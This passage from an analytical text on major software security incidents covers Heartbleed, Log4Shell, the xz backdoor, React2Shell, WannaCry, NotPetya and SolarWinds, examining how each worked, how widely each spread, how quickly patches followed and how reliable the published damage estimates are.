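On 7 April 2014, the OpenSSL project announced a flaw in its library for encrypting internet connections, which websites, mail servers and many other services used. The flaw, soon called Heartbleed, was in a small feature that lets one computer check that the other is still connected. The first computer sends some data and states its length, and the second sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the amount of data received. If an attacker sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned that byte and whatever came after it in memory, which could include passwords or the private key that proved the site's identity. The fix was to ignore any such message that claimed to be longer than it was.

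The heartbeat feature had been in OpenSSL since March 2012. Most websites had no use for it, but it was on by default, and owners could turn it off only by rebuilding the library.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) estimates that between about 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable before the announcement. Nobody had counted the sites with this feature by then, so the paper works from indirect evidence. Two days after the announcement, 60% of these sites still supported the feature, and 91% of those ran server software that could have had the flaw, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit is based on support for two newer encryption standards that had arrived in the same version of OpenSSL. In a separate survey, about 33% of sites supported at least one of them, and 73% of those ran affected server software. One of the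 groups that discovered the flaw had suggested 66%, but that was the combined market share of the two main web server programs.

The range of 24% to 55% also shows that websites were not a complete monoculture. Microsoft's web server and several other encryption libraries did not have the flaw. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable, including Google, Yahoo and Netflix, while Amazon, Facebook and Twitter were not.

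The largest sites patched quickly. After 22 hours only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours none of the top 500 were. Across the top million, 11% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days and about 3% after almost two months. The scanner sometimes missed vulnerable machines, so the true shares were probably a little higher.

Many owners did not know they had OpenSSL. Durumeric and colleagues found the flaw in printers, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops. Just over half of the 589,000 machines still vulnerable on 24 April were such devices, and their administrators probably had no way to patch many of them. Even some sites that ran Microsoft's web server were exposed, because separate equipment in front of it handled the encryption.

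Patching also did not undo a theft that had already happened. A site that might have lost its private key needed a new key and a new certificate, the digital document browsers use to check which key belongs to the site. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of vulnerable machines received the patch in that time. One in seven of the sites with a new certificate kept the old key, so the new certificate did not protect them. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found that owners had not replaced over 73% of vulnerable certificates after three weeks. The replacement rate here is somewhat higher than 10%, probably because it includes owners who had patched in the first two days.

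There is little direct evidence of Heartbleed attacks. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from three research networks and a decoy server and found no attempt to use the flaw before it was announced, though the recordings covered only part of the two years it had existed. The first attempt came about 21 hours after the announcement. They counted 5,948 attempts by the end of April, but nearly 4,000 came from a single public service that checked sites for the flaw, and attackers succeeded against 12 machines.

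The known thefts varied greatly in size. Twelve customers of the bitcoin exchange BTCJam lost about $6,500, which they got back. Canada's tax agency said that someone had used Heartbleed to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers, and the security firm TrustedSec blamed the bug for the theft of 4.5 million patient records from an American hospital chain. Servers did not normally log heartbeat messages, so other victims may never have known.

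### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep logs, which are records of events such as logins and errors. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a user's proposal for a feature that let Log4j fetch information from elsewhere while writing a log entry. Log4j searched the text it was recording for instructions to fetch information, and that text often came from strangers. Someone without a password could therefore type a specially written name into a login form and make the program contact a computer of their choice, download code from it and run it.

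An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported this flaw, later known as Log4Shell, to the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021. Apache, the non-profit organisation that supports Log4j, released a fixed version on 10 December, the day after the flaw became public. Researchers then found further flaws, and Apache issued three more upgrades by 28 December, so an organisation that installed every release had to upgrade the same systems four times in less than three weeks.

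Finding those systems was harder. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), developers had built Log4j into thousands of other software packages, ordinary scans often missed it, and Apache had no list of its users. The US government had set up the Board to investigate major cyber incidents, and this was its first case. Forscey and colleagues put the number of affected devices at "millions, or perhaps billions", a range that mainly shows how uncertain the number was.

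Organisations could not upgrade many commercial products until the supplier released a new version. In the meantime, some deleted the file that contained the flawed feature, and others blocked outgoing connections so that a vulnerable program could not fetch the attacker's code. CISA published a list of affected products that anyone could add to.

The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups that represented users of software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product and could in theory have shown owners where to look. None reported finding a vulnerable copy of Log4j that way. The lists often left out version numbers, and there was little software to read them automatically. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, more than 16 years of full-time work for one person. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

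The recorded damage was small relative to this effort. By July 2022 the Board had not learned of any significant attack that used the flaw, including on critical infrastructure, and it judged that exploitation had been less common than many experts had predicted. It warned, however, that nobody kept a central record of attacks and that reporting was mostly voluntary. The Board also heard of several ransomware incidents and of intrusions by government-backed groups. In November 2022, CISA reported that hackers backed by the Iranian government had entered a federal agency's network through a server that still had the flaw.

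### The xz backdoor and React2Shell

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidents, but in 2024 someone deliberately tried to put a similar weakness into XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. For years, one unpaid volunteer had done most of the work on it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending in useful changes and gained the right to publish new releases, without having to break in as the SolarWinds attackers did.

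The versions of XZ Utils released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. It targeted SSH, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. SSH does not need XZ Utils, but some Linux distributions had modified it to use another component that did. This indirect dependency let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first affected release. By then it had reached test versions and a few fast-moving editions of Linux, but not the stable editions that most servers run. There are no confirmed victims. Open code helped Freund find the cause, but he began looking only because the backdoor slowed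 logins.

React2Shell was a flaw in React, a popular library for building websites. Newer versions of React can run part of a site's program on the server. React did not properly check the data that browsers sent to this part, so a single web request could make the server run an attacker's code, even with default settings. A researcher reported the flaw to React's maintainers at Meta on 29 November 2025, and they announced it with a fix on 3 December.

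Estimates of exposure changed greatly within days. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, first counted over 77,000 internet addresses. CyberInsider's *React2Shell exploitation explodes as botnets now join the fray* reported that the count had fallen to 29,000 by Sunday 7 December. Shadowserver then improved its scans and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, found more than 165,000 addresses and 644,000 domains with potentially vulnerable code. The number of vulnerable machines is unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in a day or two, so the earlier scans probably missed most of them.

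Attacks began almost at once. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed that a working exploit was public on 4 December. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, monitored 635 unused internet addresses, accepting incoming connections and recording the data sent. They saw no exploit traffic before the announcement and a rapid increase after it. In January 2026, GreyNoise's *React2Shell Update* reported that the attacks showed no sign of abating and had come from more than 8,000 addresses.

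The number of known victims was far smaller. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) reported several hundred compromised machines, while its security software detected React on tens of thousands of devices. Most of the successful exploits came from security teams testing their own organisations' defences. Real attackers mostly installed cryptocurrency miners, though some also tried to steal passwords and keys for cloud services. CyberScoop's *React2Shell vulnerability fallout spreads* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks counted more than 60 victim organisations, though both companies could count only the victims they could see.

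### Were these the largest incidents?

People often call flaws like these the largest software incidents ever, and they have a good case if size means reach, the number of victims exposed. Two days after Heartbleed was announced, about two million machines serving encrypted websites were still vulnerable, more than five times as many as Code Red infected.

The case is much weaker for the damage that followed, and attack attempts are a poor measure of it. The internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts a second against Log4j five days after that flaw became public. For React2Shell, it was seeing over 14 million an hour, or about 3,900 a second, after two weeks, according to The Stack's *React2Shell exploits are going wild and even Microsoft is struggling*. Many attempts come from researchers or from automated scans that try every address, whether or not the machine there has the flaw.

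Products also use the same shared library in different ways. To exploit Log4j, an attacker had to find where a particular program logged text from outside, and a method that worked on one product could fail on another. This may help explain why neither Log4Shell nor React2Shell led to a worm on the scale of Code Red, which could attack every vulnerable server in the same way.

Repair labour could still make Log4Shell one of the most expensive incidents. At an assumed $100 an hour, the federal department's 33,000 hours would have cost $3.3 million. If a thousand organisations had spent as much, the total would be $3.3 billion, more than Computer Economics' estimate for Code Red. Nobody has collected the figures needed to check this total. It also excludes the cost of work that organisations put off, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the response had delayed repairs of other flaws.

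Emergency repairs can also cause damage. According to Breached.company (2025), a news site that covers data breaches, a filter that Cloudflare rushed out against React2Shell caused an outage affecting 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries. The outage lasted about 25 minutes but probably interrupted more websites than the known React2Shell attacks did.

### One fix for everyone

Defenders of shared code can point to the same cases. If every company wrote its own encryption software, Heartbleed could not have happened, but thousands of private programs would have their own flaws. Few outsiders would look for those flaws, and each company would have to find and fix them alone. With a shared library, one discovery and one correction can protect all its users.

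| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | React2Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report to the maintainers | 1 April 2014 | 24 November 2021 | 29 November 2025 |
| Fixed version released | 7 April | 10 December | 3 December |
| Days between the two | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| First exploitation observed | 8 April | 1 December, probably a test | by 5 December |

Large suppliers can make repairs even faster. Ten networks, nearly all run by hosting or cloud companies, held more than half of the machines still vulnerable to Heartbleed two days after the announcement. When three of the hosting companies patched their machines two weeks later, the share of all encrypted web servers with the flaw fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. The same drop would have taken far longer if thousands of separate owners had needed to act.

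This advantage depends on coordination, which was uneven. Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014 and patched its own servers that day, and Cloudflare and another large internet company, Akamai, learned of it before the public announcement. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper, whose products many other organisations relied on, learned of it only from that announcement. Developing fixes in public can also alert attackers. Apache's proposed fix for Log4j was publicly visible by 30 November, ten days before the official release. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought that the Chinese security firm whose post made the flaw public might have found it by studying a test version of the fix, but could not confirm this.

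A fix also does not help owners who do not know they need it. Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether notifying them would help. They randomly divided the contacts for networks with vulnerable machines into two groups and emailed one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the second. Seventeen of the people who replied also answered a short survey. All had already heard of Heartbleed, and their most common explanations were that they did not control the remaining machines or had missed them in their own scans.

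Sharing a library also means that one careful review can benefit every user, but the work often falls to volunteers. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that someone with the right security experience could have spotted the Log4j flaw in 2013, when the project added the vulnerable feature. The volunteers who ran the project lacked the resources for such a review.

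## WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

Large internet worms had been rare since Conficker when two spread within seven weeks of each other in 2017. Both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) report in *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study, that the agency kept the flaw to itself for five years. In March 2017, reportedly after a warning, Microsoft released a patch for the versions of Windows it still supported. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April.

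Owners had about two months to install the patch before WannaCry started spreading on 12 May, and more than three months before NotPetya did on 27 June. The patch protected computers from WannaCry but did not reliably protect them from NotPetya.

### WannaCry and the English hospitals

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. Like Code Red, it found vulnerable machines across the internet by itself. Steinberg and colleagues put its speed at up to 10,000 computers an hour. Forscey and colleagues report more than 230,000 infected computers within a day, well below Code Red's one-day total in 2001, when far fewer computers were online. The White House, which in December 2017 blamed North Korea for the attack, counted victims in more than 150 countries. Paying the ransom did not unlock the files, and victims stopped paying once they learned this.

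Before locking a computer, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address, and it quit if it got an answer. On the evening of 12 May, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address, which nobody owned, to track the infections. He did not know that this would turn the worm off. Because every copy checked the same address, registering it stopped all copies that could reach it. At the December briefing, Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, said that "to some degree, we got lucky".

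The best evidence of WannaCry's effects on its victims comes from the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which covers England's National Health Service (NHS). The Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and some other services. WannaCry locked computers at 34 of the 80. The other 46 did not report being infected, although some had a few infected devices.

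Some of these 46 trusts had trouble because they turned off their email and other systems as a precaution, having received no central advice in time. Others could not see patient records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust that had shut down. Some disconnected from N3, the network that linked all NHS sites in England and along which the worm was spreading. As in 1988, disconnecting protected clean machines but cut their owners off from information. Many trusts could not exchange emails with the national bodies running the response, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones.

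The worm also locked computers at 595 general practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled hospital appointments and estimated a total of about 19,500, based on the usual number of follow-up appointments for each first appointment. The cancellations included at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, and according to the health department and the National Crime Agency, none paid the ransom. In October 2018 the health department estimated that the attack cost the NHS about £92 million in lost output and IT work.

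All the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. The NHS's technology agency had told trusts to install it on 17 March and again on 28 April. The older Windows XP, for which Microsoft released a patch only after the attack, ran on about 5% of NHS computers and equipment. Correctly set firewalls would have kept the worm out even without the patch. Amyas Morse, the head of the Audit Office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" in a statement quoted on the *NHS cyber attack* page of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

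The infected trusts were probably no more careless than others. Before the attack, the technology agency had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two of the NHS's regions. NHS England says this is because the worm reached them before Hutchins registered the address. Size also seems to have mattered, since 23 of the 34 employed more people than the median trust. The Audit Office had little evidence of why, but it noted that merged trusts often ran many versions of Windows and that the worm could spread by itself through a large Windows network.

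### How NotPetya reached patched machines

According to the British and American governments, Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, launched NotPetya against Ukraine. It first spread through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about a million businesses, or 80% of those in Ukraine, used for their taxes. The attackers stole an employee's password at the small company that made the program and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then gained administrator rights and hid a back door in the program's updates.

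Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction of the attack for the US Department of Energy, dates the infected M.E.Doc update to 22 June. Customers installed it because it came from their usual supplier in the usual way. It seemed harmless until 27 June, when the software received a command to load and run NotPetya.

A company that had patched every Windows computer could still receive NotPetya through its tax software, because the attackers were not using the Windows flaw at this stage. The later SolarWinds, Kaseya and MOVEit attacks also reached organisations through software they trusted.

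NotPetya then searched the infected computer's memory for passwords with a version of Mimikatz, a tool that a French programmer had written in 2011 to demonstrate a weakness in Windows. Windows kept encrypted passwords in memory so that users did not have to keep retyping them, but it kept the key there too. NotPetya used the recovered passwords to log in to other computers on the network through two ordinary Windows administration tools, so its activity looked like an administrator's routine work. It could also spread to computers without the patch through EternalBlue or a second leaked exploit.

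Only two of NotPetya's four ways of moving between computers needed a missing patch. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how NotPetya could break into an unpatched computer, take the passwords it found there, and use them to enter patched ones. How far it got depended on whose passwords it found. An ordinary employee's account might open one or two machines, while the account of someone who managed the whole network could open nearly all of them. In the equation for Code Red, *N* was the number of machines with the flaw, but for NotPetya inside a company it was closer to the number of Windows machines that would accept a stolen password.

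Finally, NotPetya restarted the computer and showed a false message about repairing the disk while it encrypted the data. It then demanded a $300 ransom. The demand was a disguise, because the attackers had not kept track of the codes needed to decrypt anyone's files.

### Maersk, from one server to the whole company

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity in 2017 and ran 76 ports. One computer in its Odessa office had M.E.Doc, for filing Ukrainian taxes, and installed the infected update on 22 June. An administrator logged in to that computer on 26 June, leaving powerful credentials on it that NotPetya found the next day.

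On 27 June NotPetya spread through Maersk's global network in seven minutes. Within about an hour it had encrypted the infected machines and disabled the company's computer systems worldwide. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the network, too late to protect much of it. This was tight coupling in Perrow's sense, and it resulted partly from the company's own decisions. Maersk's technology managers had warned of outdated operating systems and too few barriers between parts of the network. They had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but it did not count towards their bonuses and never went ahead.

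Seventeen of the ports could not operate normally. Crane operators could not load or unload ships carrying thousands of containers, trucks queued at the gates, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. The booking system, the main source of shipping revenue, was also down. After several days, employees began recording cargo on paper and taking orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

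Maersk hired the consulting firm Deloitte and set up a recovery centre in Britain, where up to 600 people worked at a time. They found backups of most individual servers, but none of the roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that held the map of the network and the record of who could use what. Maersk had set up the domain controllers to restore one another, which would have worked if one or several had failed. But NotPetya had wiped every one that was connected, so there was nothing to copy from.

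The recovery team at a company with about 75,000 employees called hundreds of colleagues around the world and found one surviving domain controller, in Ghana. The recovery depended on this machine, which had survived because a power cut took the office offline before NotPetya could reach it. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain.

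Maersk's ports came back first, then its booking system. The terminals took more than a week to get back to near normal, and most staff waited nearly two weeks for their computers. Steinberg and colleagues report that Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while Idaho National Laboratory counts 49,000 computers and 3,500 of the company's 6,200 servers. Full recovery took almost two months.

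Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, put the cost at $250 million to $300 million and said shipping volume fell only 20% because employees handled the rest by hand. Some staff reportedly thought the cost estimate was too low. A former technology chief later put the cost at $350 million, including $30 million for recovery.

### Where the $10 billion came from

The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide cost is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in August 2018 and that Bossert, who had by then left the government, confirmed to him. When the White House publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, it said only that the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage" (quoted in Dark Reading's *White House*). The government published no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether the $10 billion includes losses among the victims'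 customers.

Tom Johansmeyer, whose work on the costs of cyber events also bears on the Code Red estimate, tried to find the money. In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he traced about $4.9 billion:

| Victim | Traced loss |
|---|---|
| Merck (pharmaceuticals) | $1.7 billion |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | $1 billion |
| Maersk | $0.3 billion |
| Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others | $1.3 billion |
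| Ukraine | up to $0.56 billion |

No one has traced the remaining $5.1 billion in losses to specific victims. Johansmeyer assumes that other victims lost little, because large listed companies would have had to disclose heavy losses. He guesses that Russia's own losses were perhaps $245 million, based on what Maersk and Merck lost relative to their revenue.

Parts of the $4.9 billion are also uncertain. The figure for Merck comes from insurance data, but the company reported a cost of about $670 million for 2017. FedEx reported $400 million. Using the companies' own figures lowers the traced total to about $3.3 billion. The estimate for Ukraine is even less certain. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traces it to a remark by the country's finance minister, who gave 0.5% of national income as his boldest assumption. Johansmeyer suggests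 that the true loss may have been as low as $200 million.

The $10 billion estimate of NotPetya's damage may not be too high, because small companies, private companies and public bodies do not have to report such losses, and Ukraine had many such organizations. But only a third to a half of the estimate rests on identified losses. The uncertainty matters beyond this attack because NotPetya weighs heavily in datasets of extreme losses.

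Estimates of WannaCry's cost are no more reliable. Steinberg and colleagues give about $4 billion, and the Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, cites $4 billion to $8 billion. For 200,000 computers, that is $20,000 to $40,000 each. Maersk lost about $7,000 for each computer it replaced, even though its entire business had stopped. At that rate, WannaCry's 230,000 machines would have cost about $1.6 billion.

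### Losses among the victims' customers

Companies that relied on Maersk had losses in addition to Maersk's own. The head of one American trucking association estimated that truckers alone had lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody repaid. Factories waiting for parts lost production too. Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, measured such losses across many industries.

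One study of NotPetya's effects on supply chains used regulatory filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles to identify the companies that the malware hit directly. Excluding Ukrainian and Russian firms and those without usable data left eight large listed companies. A commercial database of business relationships showed 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these eight. The study compared the customers' and suppliers' profits from 2014 to 2018 with those of similar firms that had no such link to the eight.

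The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that two American makers of medical equipment are about the same size, and that one ships its goods with Maersk and the other with Evergreen, which NotPetya did not hit. If the profits of the two companies moved together until 2017 and then only the Maersk customer's profits fell, the attack is a likely cause. Written as an equation, the comparison is:

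*Y* = *α* + *β*(*Post* × *Affected*) + *ξ* + *η* + *ε*

*Y* is a firm's operating profit for the year divided by its assets. *Post* is 1 in 2017 and 2018 and 0 before, and *Affected* is 1 for firms linked to a victim and 0 for others. The term *ξ* removes lasting differences between firms, and *η* removes anything that affected all firms of the same industry, country and size in the same year. *α* is a constant and *ε* is what the equation does not explain. The number of interest is *β*, the extra change in profit among firms linked to a victim.

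Customers' profit relative to assets fell by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical firm's ratio. Four other versions of the comparison gave falls of between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The standard error was 0.6 points, so the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. For suppliers the fall was 0.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because they could still deliver their goods or sell them elsewhere. The customers' own customers showed no effect.

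Having alternative suppliers seems to have protected customers. Those with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Affected customers also used up cash, borrowed more and paid higher interest, but did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with suppliers in the victim's industry than similar firms did, and in 2018 they were more likely to stop buying from the victim.

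The most quoted result is the estimate by Crosignani and colleagues that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion lost by the eight victims. *Pirates without borders*, the journal version by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), repeats the four-fold figure. The dollar estimate is much less well supported than the finding that profits fell. The economists say they calculated it from the 1.3-point fall and from the number of affected customers, their assets and their profits. By the averages in the paper, these customers together earned about $560 billion a year, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion. But a fall of 1.3 percentage points in profit relative to assets is not the same as a 1.3% fall in profit.

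A 1.3-point fall across the customers' combined assets of roughly $9.1 trillion would mean a loss of about $118 billion a year, which is hard to believe when the eight victims together lost $1.8 billion. A likely explanation is that the regression gives a company with $600 million in assets as much weight as one with $136 billion, and the biggest companies probably lost a much smaller share of their assets than the small ones did. The study is therefore good evidence that losses passed to customers but poor evidence of how large they were. It may also miss some losses, because a customer of a private company that never disclosed an infection would have been in the comparison group.

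### Why the infection count explains so little

Connections within and between organisations explain more of the damage in 2017 than the number of infected machines does. Ukraine is the clearest example. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Ukraine had 75% of NotPetya's recorded infections, but its share of the $4.9 billion in traced losses is at most 11%. The gap is wide even allowing for the limits of the data. The infection figure came from the security company ESET, which could see only some infections, and Ukrainian losses are probably under-reported. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but that figure fits the country's share of infections much better than its share of losses.

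Maersk's accounts support the same conclusion. If recovery cost $30 million, replacing and rebuilding the computers cost roughly $600 each, and the other nine-tenths or more of the company's $350 million loss came chiefly from business lost while the machines were down.

The eight companies in the Federal Reserve study also differed greatly in how much they lost for their size:

| Company | Reported cost | Assets | Cost as a share of assets |
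|---|---|---|---|
| Nuance | $92 million | $5.8 billion | 1.6% |
| FedEx | $400 million | $33.1 billion | 1.2% |
| Merck | $670 million | $98.2 billion | 0.7% |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | $7.7 billion | 0.6% |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | $24.2 billion | 0.5% |
| Maersk | $300 million | $68.8 billion | 0.4% |
| Mondelez | $180 million | $66.8 billion | 0.3% |
| WPP | $15 million | $41.6 billion | 0.04% |

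Crosignani and colleagues say WPP, a British advertising group, lost little because its systems were not fully integrated. NotPetya got in but could not spread from one part of the group to all the others. An advertising agency can also work around a lost computer more easily than a port can, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the separation.

A company that had installed the March patch everywhere was safe from WannaCry's exploit, but its protection from NotPetya also depended on which suppliers could send it updates and how many machines a single administrator's password could open. NotPetya was also designed to destroy data, and WannaCry might have done far more harm if Hutchins had registered the address a few days later.

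## SolarWinds, Kaseya and MOVEit

The NotPetya attackers got into companies across Ukraine by breaking into the small firm that made the companies' tax software. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise, an attack on a supplier's software or service that passes to its customers. The attackers do the difficult work once, and every customer that trusts the supplier then lets them in.

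Ordinary defences do little against a tampered update. A firewall blocks connections that nobody inside the network asked for, but customers request updates themselves. Their computers check the update's digital signature, which the supplier creates with a secret key once the file is finished. A valid signature proves that the file came from the supplier and has not changed since it was signed, but it cannot reveal earlier tampering. In 2020, attackers exploited this gap to put a back door into Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds for monitoring and managing networks. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) notes that federal agencies used Orion widely.

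### How the back door got into Orion

The attackers were in SolarWinds' systems by January 2019, according to Merrigan and Phillips (2021), lawyers who answered the US Senate's questions for the company. Investigators never established whether they got in through an unknown flaw in another company's product, by guessing passwords or by tricking an employee. The attackers studied the company's development systems for at least nine months. To test whether they could get their own code into the finished product, they added harmless code to the version of Orion released in October 2019, and it shipped without anyone noticing.

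By 20 February 2020 the attackers had a tool ready to tamper with Orion's build, the automated process that turns source code into a finished program. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the firms SolarWinds hired to investigate, describes how the tool checked every second whether a build of Orion had begun. If so, it replaced one source file with a copy containing the back door, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. It also checked that the original was the version it expected, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and sent programmers looking for the cause.

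SolarWinds' stored source code therefore stayed clean, so reviewers would have found nothing wrong with it. The Hacker News (2020) reported that the company's own release process then compiled, signed and delivered the malicious code.

Outside testing would probably not have caught the back door either. Earlier versions of Orion had passed a security evaluation called Common Criteria, but an evaluation can take up to a year, and SolarWinds had not submitted the three tainted versions. The company told the Senate that the tests were not deep enough to find it anyway.

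SolarWinds released the tainted versions between March and June 2020, and the attackers then removed their code from the company's build system. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* mentions two customer reports that may have been early signs of the back door. Two outside security companies helped investigate the first, but nobody found the cause of either.

The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the attack after investigating odd activity in its network in November 2020. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that almost 100 people followed every lead until only the earliest trace of the intruders was left, on a server running Orion. They took apart the update, which had 18,000 files and more than a million lines of low-level code,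 and found the back door. Mandia called it "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, about nine months after the first tainted release.

SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. To repeat the attack, an intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way. This makes the build process more diverse, but every customer still receives the same program.

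### From 18,000 customers to about 100

SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded a tainted version of its software, a figure that news reports often wrongly gave as the number of organisations hacked. The company had 300,000 customers in total, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains why far fewer were hacked. Some customers never installed the version they had downloaded. Others installed it on servers without internet access, so the back door could not contact the attackers. Among the rest, a sample of internet address lookups indicated that only a very small proportion of servers had communicated with the attackers. The company estimated from this that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers.

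The government's count was only slightly higher than the estimate from SolarWinds, which had an interest in a low number. The attackers had complete access to files and email at nine or more federal agencies and about 100 private companies, according to *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021). The government's count was probably higher because the same attackers also used other routes. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, told the hearing that some victims did not use SolarWinds products.

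At these organisations the attackers first stole the keys and credentials that identified users, which let them log in as employees. They then read the email and documents of particular people, and at some companies they copied source code. They also stole tools that FireEye used to test its clients' defences.

They had good reason to leave the other customers alone, because each extra victim raised the risk of discovery. If every organisation they entered had a 1% chance of noticing them, independently of the others, the chance that none would notice would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, with 100 victims and about one in 23,000 with 1,000. Nobody knows the real odds, but one victim's discovery did expose the whole operation.

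Spying also took a lot of labour. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports Mandia's testimony that the intruders would spend three hours in FireEye's systems one day and return for a couple of hours a week later, because they had 60 to 100 other organisations to work on. They used different internet addresses for each victim, so investigators could not use one victim's set to find the others. Microsoft estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. Most of the 18,000 customers probably had little that a foreign intelligence service wanted.

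An attacker who wanted to cause damage would have faced fewer of these constraints. Mandia testified that "Disruption would have been easier than what they did", as quoted in CRN's *10 Boldest Statements From The SolarWinds Senate Hearing*. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) said the compromise had enabled the SVR to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems.

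The SolarWinds attackers could have put code in the Orion update to erase data on a fixed date, after thousands of customers had installed it. That code would not have needed to contact anyone, so it would have worked even on servers without internet access. The damage inside each organisation would have depended on what else the Orion server could control, and network management software usually has access to much of the network. Customers who had not installed the update would have been safe, and if the code had run early at one customer, the others would have had a warning.

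Participants at the hearing disagreed about how much weight to give to damage that did not happen. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the operation reckless and compared the attackers to a burglar who turns off every alarm in a city to get into one apartment. Marco Rubio, the committee's vice-chairman, accepted that an operation of this size could have caused chaos if its aim had been disruption, but said that the known facts pointed to spying. Smith's view is supported by the fact that the back door went to as many as 180 times as many customers as the attackers hacked. Everyone who had installed the update also needed to check whether the attackers had used the back door.

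Installing updates promptly usually makes computers safer, as Microsoft's patches did against Code Red and WannaCry, but SolarWinds customers who ignored the update were safer than those who installed it.

### Kaseya, 2021

Kaseya, a software company in Miami, makes VSA, a tool for managing computers remotely. Many of its customers are managed service providers, companies that look after the computers of small businesses such as dentists' offices and restaurants. A provider can use VSA to install software on all its clients' machines at once, and so can anyone who takes over the provider's VSA server.

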